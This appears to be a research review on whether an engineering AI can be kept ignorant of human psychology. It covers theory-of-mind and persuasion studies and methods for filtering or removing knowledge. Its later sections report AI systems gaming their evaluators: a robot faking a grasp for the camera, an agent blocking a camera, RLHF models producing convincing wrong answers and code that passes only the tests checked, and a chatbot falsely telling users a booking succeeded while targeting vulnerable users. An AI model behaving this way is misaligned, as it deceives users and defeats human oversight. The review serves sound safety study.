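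Imitation made the model worse at every task in the table that required little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between imitation and reinforcement learning in more than 20 existing models, and they traced it to how much each method disturbed what the model already knew. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problem. How developers teach engineering can therefore affect a model's other skills as much as the engineering itself does.

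None of these tests measured theory of mind or persuasion. The experiment shows that technical training can improve skills outside its subject, but not whether the improvement extends to understanding people.

### Theory of mind

Some evidence on that comes from "reasoning models", which developers train, largely on mathematics and code, to work through a problem at length before answering. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three tests of theory of mind. HiToM uses stories with nested beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks the ball is. ToMATO asks what people in a conversation believe, want or feel, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The scores below are percentages, with the non-reasoning version first:

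| Test | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4 → 54.9 | 55.8 → 48.1 | 58.6 → 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 78.2 → 74.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 73.2 → 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 76.3 → 80.1 | 67.4 → 72.9 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come from the same base model, so comparing them is fairly close to a before-and-after test of the training. Each Qwen pair is a single model with its reasoning switched off and then on, which tests the effect of thinking for longer, not of the training. Neither kind of comparison shows a consistent gain.

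Longer reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 per cent at its highest. Some of the failures may have been answers cut off by the length limit. Gong and colleagues generally limited answers to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, and R1's mistakes on HiToM were most common in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The reasoning models also did much better without a list of possible answers, because with one they had looked for the option that fitted best instead of working the problem out. So the scores show that technical training doesn't reliably strengthen theory of mind, but not that it weakens it.

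Reasoning models seem more dependable on tests of social understanding. In a classic false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look. Older language models could pass this test but fail if someone changed a detail, for instance by making the box transparent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that reasoning models coped better with such changes. The researchers thought the models were finding the right answer more reliably, and doubted that the models had learned a new kind of social reasoning.

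Whether training gives a model a new skill or makes an existing one more reliable may matter less to someone worried about manipulation. If training raises a model's accuracy at reading inspectors from 60 to 95 per cent, the model hasn't learned to do anything new, but it would be much better at choosing which inspector to mislead.

Training aimed at theory of mind has clearer effects. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about other minds. These models did 10 per cent better on complex nested beliefs than models trained by imitation. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small models improved by 22 to 65 per cent on the tests they had practised and did well on harder versions of the same puzzles, but didn't acquire a general skill. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need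 Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models with 3 billion weights or fewer raised their scores without producing reasoning a person could follow. Practice on one kind of theory-of-mind puzzle doesn't always help a small model with another kind, so practice on algebra will probably help even less.

But general models already have a fair amount of this skill. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 82.2 per cent on ToMATO, higher than any of the reasoning models. So even if more technical training doesn't change a model's theory of mind, the model still understands people fairly well.

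### What makes a model persuasive?

Theory-of-mind tests measure whether a model understands characters in a story, while persuasion requires it to change a real person's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

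They could then estimate the effects of several changes separately, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pretraining | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

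The first row is a forecast for models larger than the best of early 2025, and it assumes that persuasion keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. To gain as much from size alone, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing (10^(3.5 ÷ 1.59)).

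The persuasion training in the table used a second AI model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second picked one. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The first model's weights stayed the same, so it became more persuasive without getting better at mathematics or engineering. This is some evidence that social and technical skill are separate, but it doesn't show that technical skill can rise alone.

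Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the models persuaded mainly by finding and using information quickly. Facts worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Psychological techniques, such as appealing to a person's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. An engineering AI would have plenty of information about its own designs, so it could be persuasive about them even if it understood its audience poorly.

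When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o gave more information, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

Newer models are more persuasive than older ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models changed opinions more than real campaign advertisements did (0.136 points versus 0.059 on the paper's scale). Older models had been about as persuasive as the advertisements.

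In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When both asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised about 15 pence more per person.

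The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In a second experiment, the researchers coached the debaters for eight hours and limited one version of the AI to short replies at human speed. The coached debaters and the limited AI did equally well. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion between groups, and the AI had no clear advantage once the researchers adjusted for that number. So the AI's superhuman result seems to come mostly from writing quickly and knowing a lot, which are also useful in engineering. The results don't suggest that the AI understood the participants better than a world-champion debater did.

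### Ability and willingness to manipulate

Manipulation is harder to measure because a model may refuse to try. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models, usually with another AI playing the person to be persuaded. They also scored each model's general capability on knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. On a test in which models tried to change the other AI's opinion through ordinary argument, persuasion scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability.

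The correlation between models' capability and their performance varied widely across the three manipulation tests. When models played a con artist asking for money, it was −0.04. When they had to convince the other AI of something false, it was −0.57, so more capable models tended to do worse. When they had to get their partner to say a secret word without the partner noticing the trick, it was 0.58.

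The more capable models did badly at promoting falsehoods mostly because they declined to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64 per cent of the paragraphs it wrote. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. This gap may exaggerate its skill, since it may have argued more often for claims that were easier to defend. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the secret-word game. A low score on a manipulation test may therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, and further training that removed the refusals might uncover the ability.

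These comparisons are between different models, so they have the same weakness as the benchmark studies. Developers' own tests don't solve this problem either. The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which supplied the methods for the results Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, tested only that model. To find out whether technical training adds to the risk, Google would have to run the same experiments on versions of Gemini from before and after that training.

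### Which ability comes first?

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). By 2026, AI had reached that level of persuasion in text conversations about politics and charity. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 275 people individually with AI and estimated none of them to be more persuasive. The researchers didn't test face-to-face conversations, experienced negotiators or people who already knew each other.

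Altman's forecast leaves open whether AI will become superhuman at persuasion or engineering first. He could still be right if engineering came first, then persuasion, then general intelligence. Machines were superhuman at particular technical tasks long before they could out-argue a debater.

Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, predicts that AI should improve faster at engineering than at long-term strategy, because developers can train AI well only on what they can evaluate. An engineer can test a design quickly, but the only way to test a long-term strategy is to follow it and wait, perhaps for years. Knight Lee thinks evolution improved people's judgement far more than their engineering, so humans may be as bad at engineering as they are at mental arithmetic, without realising it.

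Seth Herd, a commenter on the post, replied that people learn wisdom mostly from stories of other people's successes and failures, and that an AI can read those too. Knight Lee agreed that this was a good point but doubted that reading them would help much, since people tend to repeat stories that are surprising or that confirm what they already believe. Knight Lee also allowed that an AI with poor intuition might still make excellent decisions by thinking for much longer.

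The results from mathematics training fit the general idea, because reinforcement learning produced its largest gains on problems whose answers a computer can check. But success at persuasion is also easy to check. Hackenburg and colleagues knew within minutes whether someone's opinion had changed, and used thousands of these results to train a model to choose persuasive replies. Knight Lee's argument is therefore a reason to expect AI to become skilled at engineering before strategy, but not before persuasion.

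Lasting influence is much harder to train. Five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study, AI's average effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer training a model for lasting influence would have to wait months to learn whether each attempt had worked. An AI engineer could therefore be very good at getting an inspector to approve a design the same day, but much worse at keeping her trust for ten years while she talks to colleagues and watches how the bridge holds up.

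## Can knowledge of people be kept out of a capable model?

General models learn about people from much of the same text that teaches them engineering. A developer who wanted only the engineering could filter the training text, confine knowledge of people to weights that are easy to delete, or try to erase it after training. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on dangerous biology, medicine and similar subjects, but psychology may be harder to remove.

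### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is to delete documents about the unwanted subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered the documents in stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents about the subject and listed their key terms.
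2. A program searched all the training documents for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent passed.
3. In the strict version, the program deleted everything else. In a milder version, which the researchers used only for the last part of training, a small neural network checked the remaining documents and deleted those it classified as dangerous.

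The strict filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main part of training. Checking documents took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and gave them harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. In the harder version of the test, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. However, they did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer, so they could still use information they hadn't learned in training.

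A document about something else may still include a few sentences on the unwanted subject, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In the more thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, that fraction was about 1/30.

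The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams. It lost a little knowledge of biology, but its scores in other sciences held up. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although even the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The method also applies outside language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

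### Putting a subject where developers can delete it

Filtering works badly if the developer fails to recognise much of the unwanted material. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling where a network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that examples about a chosen subject change only certain weights.

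Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works like this:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When an example is clearly about that subject, let it change only the reserved weights.
3. When an example is clearly about something else, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
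4. When it is unclear what an example is about, train on it normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered articles. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

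The method also works well when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have learned some biology, an unlabelled article about biology mostly changes those weights, so the knowledge tends to collect where the developer can delete it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one test, half of the training data had no labels. With the modules for the unwanted subjects switched off, the model was about as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. With filtering instead, it was about as good as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. Switching off the modules therefore removed more ability than filtering did, but a good deal remained.

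Developers can switch each module on or off without training another model. A company could in principle use one model with a psychology module to talk to customers, and the same model without it to design bridges. Roland and colleagues tested their method on models with up to 5 billion weights. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

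### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model further on two sets of text. It pushes the network's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, and tries to leave the activity unchanged on other text. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activity away from its original pattern instead of towards a random one.

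Both methods cost far less than training a new model. In O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. Unlike filtering, it also made models much worse at using dangerous information from a passage in the prompt. Combining the two gave the best overall protection.

Unlearning is the least lasting of these methods, probably because it hides knowledge more than it removes it. Filtering and gradient routing last considerably longer, since most of the network never learned the subject properly. None is permanent, because further training on suitable material can still teach the model the subject. That is a bigger problem for a company that publishes its model's weights than for one that keeps them private.

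### Why psychology may be harder to remove

Human motives appear in nearly all ordinary text, including technical writing, while only a small share covers dangerous biology. A report on a collapsed bridge may explain in one paragraph why a joint failed and in the next why the contractor ignored a warning. A token filter could remove the second paragraph, but it would also have to remove similar material from safety rules, instruction manuals and code comments.

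Small errors also matter more when the subject is common. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Suppose a filter catches 98 per cent of the unwanted text in a collection of that size. If the subject makes up a thousandth of the collection, 11 million tokens get through. If it makes up half, 5.5 billion do. (Both shares are invented, and the real share for psychology would depend on what counts as being about people.)

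Models can learn from such leftovers. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from a few phrases scattered through English documents. A model might likewise learn a lot about people from occasional remarks in engineering reports.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that comes from a few documents. Filtering out toxic language has had mixed results, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be offensive.

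Some knowledge of psychology is easier to filter out of training data than the rest. The finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one comes from particular experiments, and a filter could probably remove most accounts of them. But a model can learn from thousands of novels, jokes and office emails that people hate looking foolish. A filtered model might therefore know none of a professional persuader's techniques but still have some ordinary social sense.

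### Does theory of mind have its own place in the network?

If a model's understanding of people were stored in one place, developers could delete it without filtering anything. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for such a place in several language models. They estimated how much each weight mattered to a model's answers on false-belief tasks, selected the most important weights, and excluded any that were also important for ordinary text. They then overwrote the remaining selected weights with an average value.

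Overwriting selected weights, at most five in every 100,000, lowered the average theory-of-mind score of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9 to 43.4 per cent. Overwriting randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

The models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most did worse on a broad test of academic knowledge. The weights turned out to help the models keep track of the order of words. An AI that can't copy a specification accurately isn't much use as an engineer.

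It would also be a stretch to say that theory of mind is located in these weights. Wu and colleagues tried many settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which probably exaggerates the effect. Even then, one version of Qwen improved from 18.5 to 54.5 per cent on one of the false-belief tasks, and the average score of Jamba, a model that tracks word order differently, rose slightly.

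*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a similar overlap. Disabling parts of a network linked to theory of mind reduced models' ability to keep track of objects in a story about as much as it reduced their social reasoning.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland offer an explanation in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026). They gave a Qwen model three kinds of problem. In the first, Alice looks away while a food truck moves, and the model has to work out where she thinks it is. In the second, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. In the third, computer code copies a list and then changes the original. The copy keeps the old values, much as Alice keeps her old belief.

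Each problem also had a version in which nothing was out of date, because Alice saw the truck move or the copy changed along with the original. Sahin and colleagues took the output of one attention head, a component that helps decide which earlier words matter, and transferred it from one version to the other. They did this for every head and measured how far each transfer shifted the model's answer. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

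The researchers then extracted the signal for "out of date" from each kind of problem and added it to the others. On questions about beliefs, the photograph signal shifted the answer slightly more than the belief signal did. The overlap with code was less complete, as the belief signal had only 36 per cent of the effect of code's own signal on code problems.

Deleting these heads would therefore probably make the model worse at programming, although Sahin and colleagues didn't test this directly. The heads help the model detect when a record no longer matches the world, which engineers constantly have to do. For example, someone planning work on a bridge needs to know whether a drawing shows it before or after the last repair. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that technical and social skill share methods, at least in a general model. Human brains may separate the two more. Sahin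 and colleagues note that part of the human temporo-parietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

False-belief tasks test only a small part of what a manipulator needs, though. To talk an inspector into approving a bad design, an AI would also have to know what inspectors want and fear. Filtering might remove some of that knowledge, even if removing the ability to track someone's outdated belief would harm the model's engineering.

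### The behaviorist genie

Developers could also try to restrict how an AI models people, whatever information it has. Yudkowsky's proposed "behaviorist genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user and is allowed to model people only in approved ways. Besides manipulation, the proposal addresses the worry that if an AI simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation itself might be conscious.

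Arbital describes two routes to such a system, which can be called limited model classes and approved topics. With limited model classes, the AI checks its reasoning for problems that are about to require a model of a mind, and uses only models from an approved class for them. To predict how a crowd will leave a stadium, it might use something like Helbing and Molnár's pedestrian model, but it couldn't simulate what anyone was thinking.

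In the approved-topics approach, developers use an algorithm that they understand and that can't improve itself, and people approve each new subject before the AI works on it. They might approve welding and fluid flow but never ways of influencing programmers.

Limited model classes work only if the AI recognises every case in which it is modelling a person, including cases where people partly affect what it is studying. Such cases are very common in engineering. For example, the load on a bridge depends on when people travel to work, and the price of steel depends on what buyers expect.

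Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that an AI could be made to recognise a broad subject even if it knows little about it. A simple classifier could tell medical text from other text using only the internal activity of models that had learned almost no medicine, but it had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might likewise be able to detect that an AI is thinking about people, but not to tell whether its model of them is crude enough to be allowed.

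Restricting a model to approved topics would take a lot of supervision. Arbital considers a system that tries to model people in a new area once a second, with a person checking each case. If each check takes a minute, 60 people have to be checking at all times.

The Arbital reader who doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness also had a more basic objection. If developers could control an AI only as long as it didn't think about people, the reader argued, something must be deeply wrong with it, and the fault would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a strong argument against relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one against using it as an extra safeguard. A factory may put a guard on a saw even though it expects people to use the saw properly.

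### Could the system work psychology out again?

An AI that starts out ignorant of people may still learn about them. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people from an AI would encourage it to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. He concluded that it probably wasn't a good approach. One of his objections was that the things people make contain clues to how they think. A control panel, for instance, can reveal which mistakes its designer expected operators to make. Christiano also pointed out that training an AI to answer people's questions gives it information about how they understand the world.

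Christiano's broader worry was about "security through obscurity", in this case making safety depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. People can't change their psychology like a stolen password once an AI has worked it out. He allowed that a moderate leak might be harmless, and said he could imagine returning to the idea if other approaches failed.

It would also be hard to check that the AI had not learned about people. A developer could train a second network to find facts about people in the first one's internal activity. But the second network might learn those facts during its own training, in which case its answers would not be evidence of what the first one had learned.

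An AI might even have a reason to look for information about people. Shah said in his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant that an AI scientist with goals may want more resources, and so have reason to learn about the outside world, including people. He mostly accepted that ignorance of people would prevent a somewhat superhuman system from successfully turning against its developers. He was much more worried about systems far beyond that level, because they might learn about people very quickly.

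In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message", a civilisation of brilliant people discovers that aliens are simulating its world. From a small amount of data, the people work out what the aliens' universe is like, and they eventually talk the aliens into giving them internet access. Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would consider general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

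Physics is unusually easy to learn from limited data, because the same laws apply to every apple. People differ from each other, and one person may behave differently from day to day. Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) argues that intelligence alone doesn't make other people predictable or easy to control, because they change their behaviour when someone tries to manage it. Uber and Lyft drivers did this when they worked together to trigger higher fares. AI has since beaten expert debaters at changing opinions in text conversations, so people can be influenced without being very predictable. Elkus's argument is still a good reason to expect psychology to take more data to learn than physics.

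A sample-size calculation gives an idea of how much more. Suppose inspectors approve 50 per cent of borderline designs, and an AI wants to know whether a friendlier covering letter would raise this to 53 per cent. It sends the usual letter to one group of inspectors and the friendlier one to another. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then:

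2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

Here p is the approval rate and d is the change. The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.85 ÷ 0.03², or about 4,360 people per group.

The AI would need about 8,720 inspectors in all, each judging one design. If it could test its letters on only 500 designs a year, the experiment would take more than 17 years. A more intelligent AI might think of a better experiment, but it couldn't learn much more from the same yes-or-no answers.

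This limit constrains the AI when the effect is small, the AI deals with few people, and it learns only whether each person approved. Large effects take far fewer people to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the change. Detecting a 30-point rise would take only about 40 people per group.

An AI also doesn't need to be as sure as a scientist. If it tried each letter on 100 inspectors and then used whichever had done better, it would pick the better one about 66 per cent of the time. Written replies would help it more, because an inspector who writes that she never has time for the heat calculations tells the AI something it might otherwise need dozens of approvals and rejections to work out.

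A popular AI service could collect the data quickly. Each week, 1.3 million people ask ChatGPT about advanced mathematics and science. If it showed each of them one of two messages, and they arrived at a steady rate, the test would reach 8,720 people in a little over an hour.

The limit hardly matters to an AI that can read the internet, because other people have already done the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, measured which techniques of political persuasion worked best. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information from a passage they were given, so a filtered AI engineer with a search engine could probably use results like these without further training.

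To keep the AI ignorant of people, its developers would have to control what it reads at work as well as in training. Blocking the internet might not be enough, because the AI would also need the project's own files. Ten years of emails about a bridge could easily reveal which inspector approves drawings without opening the attachments, even if they never mention psychology.

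## Can a system learn to mislead people without knowing psychology?

An AI that has never read anything about people can still learn to mislead them if people score its work. Some orchids attract male wasps with flowers that look and smell like female wasps. Orchids have no understanding of wasps, but over many generations, those whose flowers fooled more wasps left more seeds. Training can work similarly. If inspectors give high scores to designs that look sound, training makes the AI more likely to produce such designs, including unsound ones.

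### Tricks without a theory of mind

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one in each pair. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained on the program's predictions. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

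The robot didn't need to know that people judge depth badly from a single camera. Some of its movements presumably happened to put the hand in the right place, those movements got high scores, and training made them more common.

The program that predicted people's choices, now usually called a reward model, is a model of people because it predicts what they approve of. It is separate from the robot, but it lets the robot practise against predicted human judgements for much longer than any person would want to watch. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a person spent less than an hour making about 900 choices, while the robot gained about 70 hours of experience.

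The more designs a system has scored, the more likely it is to produce one that misleads the scorer. Suppose one design in 10,000 happens to contain a flaw that the scorer will mistake for a strength. A system that produces a million scored designs in training will produce about 100 with this flaw. If it could submit only 500 designs a year to a human inspector, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one in the first year.

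Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, produced a similar trick in a system too simple to know anything about anybody. On a small grid, an agent has to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. If it takes 10 steps to push in one box, it scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. But if it blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes, and even if this takes 30 steps it scores 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. (The step counts are invented.)

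The agent was little more than a table of the points it could expect from each arrangement of the board, and it learned to block the camera. Nothing in the table represented the people who wanted only one box in the hole. An engineer is much harder to fool than a camera, and can become suspicious.

### Why an independent audit matters

Kumar and Garrabrant argued that people can trust their own judgement of a design more when the AI that produced it had no model of humans. If such an AI designs a city's transit system and people like the result, their approval is good evidence that the design works, because the AI knew about transport and not about what impresses people. An AI that can predict their approval might have produced a good design, or one that merely appeals to the people judging it. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares this to an exam, where the mark of a student who studies only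 past papers increasingly reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

They called what people need here an independent audit, which is a check whose errors the designer of the product could not foresee and exploit. A calculation shows what happens without one. Suppose every design has a true quality, q, and an error, e, that affects only its appearance. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The design's appearance is q + e. Someone then picks the best of 1,000 designs:

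| How they choose | Expected quality | Expected appearance |
|---|---|---|
| By true quality | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| By appearance | 2.29 | 4.58 |

The highest of 1,000 values from this bell curve is 3.24 on average. Appearance has a standard deviation of √2 because it is the sum of two independent quantities, so the best-looking design scores 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score. The best-looking design is much better than average, but it looks twice as good as it is.

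Whether a second inspector catches the mistake depends on how closely her errors match the first inspector's. If their errors are unrelated, she will rate the chosen design 2.29 on average, which is its expected quality. If she makes exactly the same errors, she will rate it 4.58 and approve it just as confidently. In general, her average rating will be 2.29 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two inspectors' errors. Hiring more inspectors from the same firm, with the same training and checklist, may therefore not help much.

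The problem gets worse if the AI knows about the inspectors. Suppose it knows enough to vary a design's appearance more widely, so that the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 designs will then appear to have a quality of 10.25, but its expected quality will be only about 1.

Kumar and Garrabrant accepted that leaving out human models wouldn't remove the problem altogether. If people find a flaw in a design, they will probably reject it, repair the AI and try again. After enough rounds, they may have an AI whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant called this "outer-loop optimisation" and considered it a weaker pressure than "in-loop optimisation", in which the AI itself searches for designs that people will approve.

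In the calculation above, ten rounds of rejection and repair are roughly like choosing the best-looking of ten designs, which gives an expected error of about 1.09. An AI that used its own model of the inspectors to compare a million designs would have an expected error of about 3.44. Considering 100,000 times as many designs only about triples the error, because extreme values are rare in a bell curve. The difference could be much larger in practice, since an AI that understands its inspectors can look for designs that exploit their weaknesses instead of drawing designs at random.

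Training on human scores falls somewhere between the two. The AI may start without any model of people, but training rewards it, perhaps millions of times, for satisfying human judgement or a reward model's prediction of that judgement. Filtering information about people out of the training text is therefore not enough to make an inspector's check independent. The training scores also have to come from something other than the inspector's judgement.

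### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes language models more convincing when they are wrong. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

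| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. The judges were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On the reading questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence, such as statistics that made a wrong answer sound authoritative, and it contradicted itself less often.

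The programming result is the most direct evidence on this question because no person scored the programs during training. Wen and colleagues had noticed that judges usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. After training, some of the model's faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge came up with, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its faulty programs had typically failed the first one. The programs it wrote after training were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their tests.

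The model had already learned from human text, so it knew something about people. But the reward depended only on whether code passed two tests, and a system could learn to earn it without knowing what a judge was thinking. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious faults in these experiments. The reading experiment cut its training passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The language model's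 accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't use human judges. They also found that the programming experiment had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

These faults make the results a poor guide to how often ordinary chatbot training has this effect. The results may be more relevant to a superhuman engineer. An inspector who can't follow a design, much like a reward model that hasn't seen the passage, has to go by how convincing the argument sounds. But a superhuman engineer could usually work out the right answer, while Wen and colleagues' model usually couldn't. The corrected experiment suggests that a model will often learn to give correct answers when that is a practical way to score well.

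### Singling out susceptible users

A model can also learn to mislead only the people on whom deception works. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. In one experiment, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

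In another experiment, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, sometimes about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few approved of encouragement to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in this second group, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. If each approval is worth one point, giving 100 users sensible advice earns 98 points, while encouraging the two who approve of it and advising the rest sensibly earns 100.

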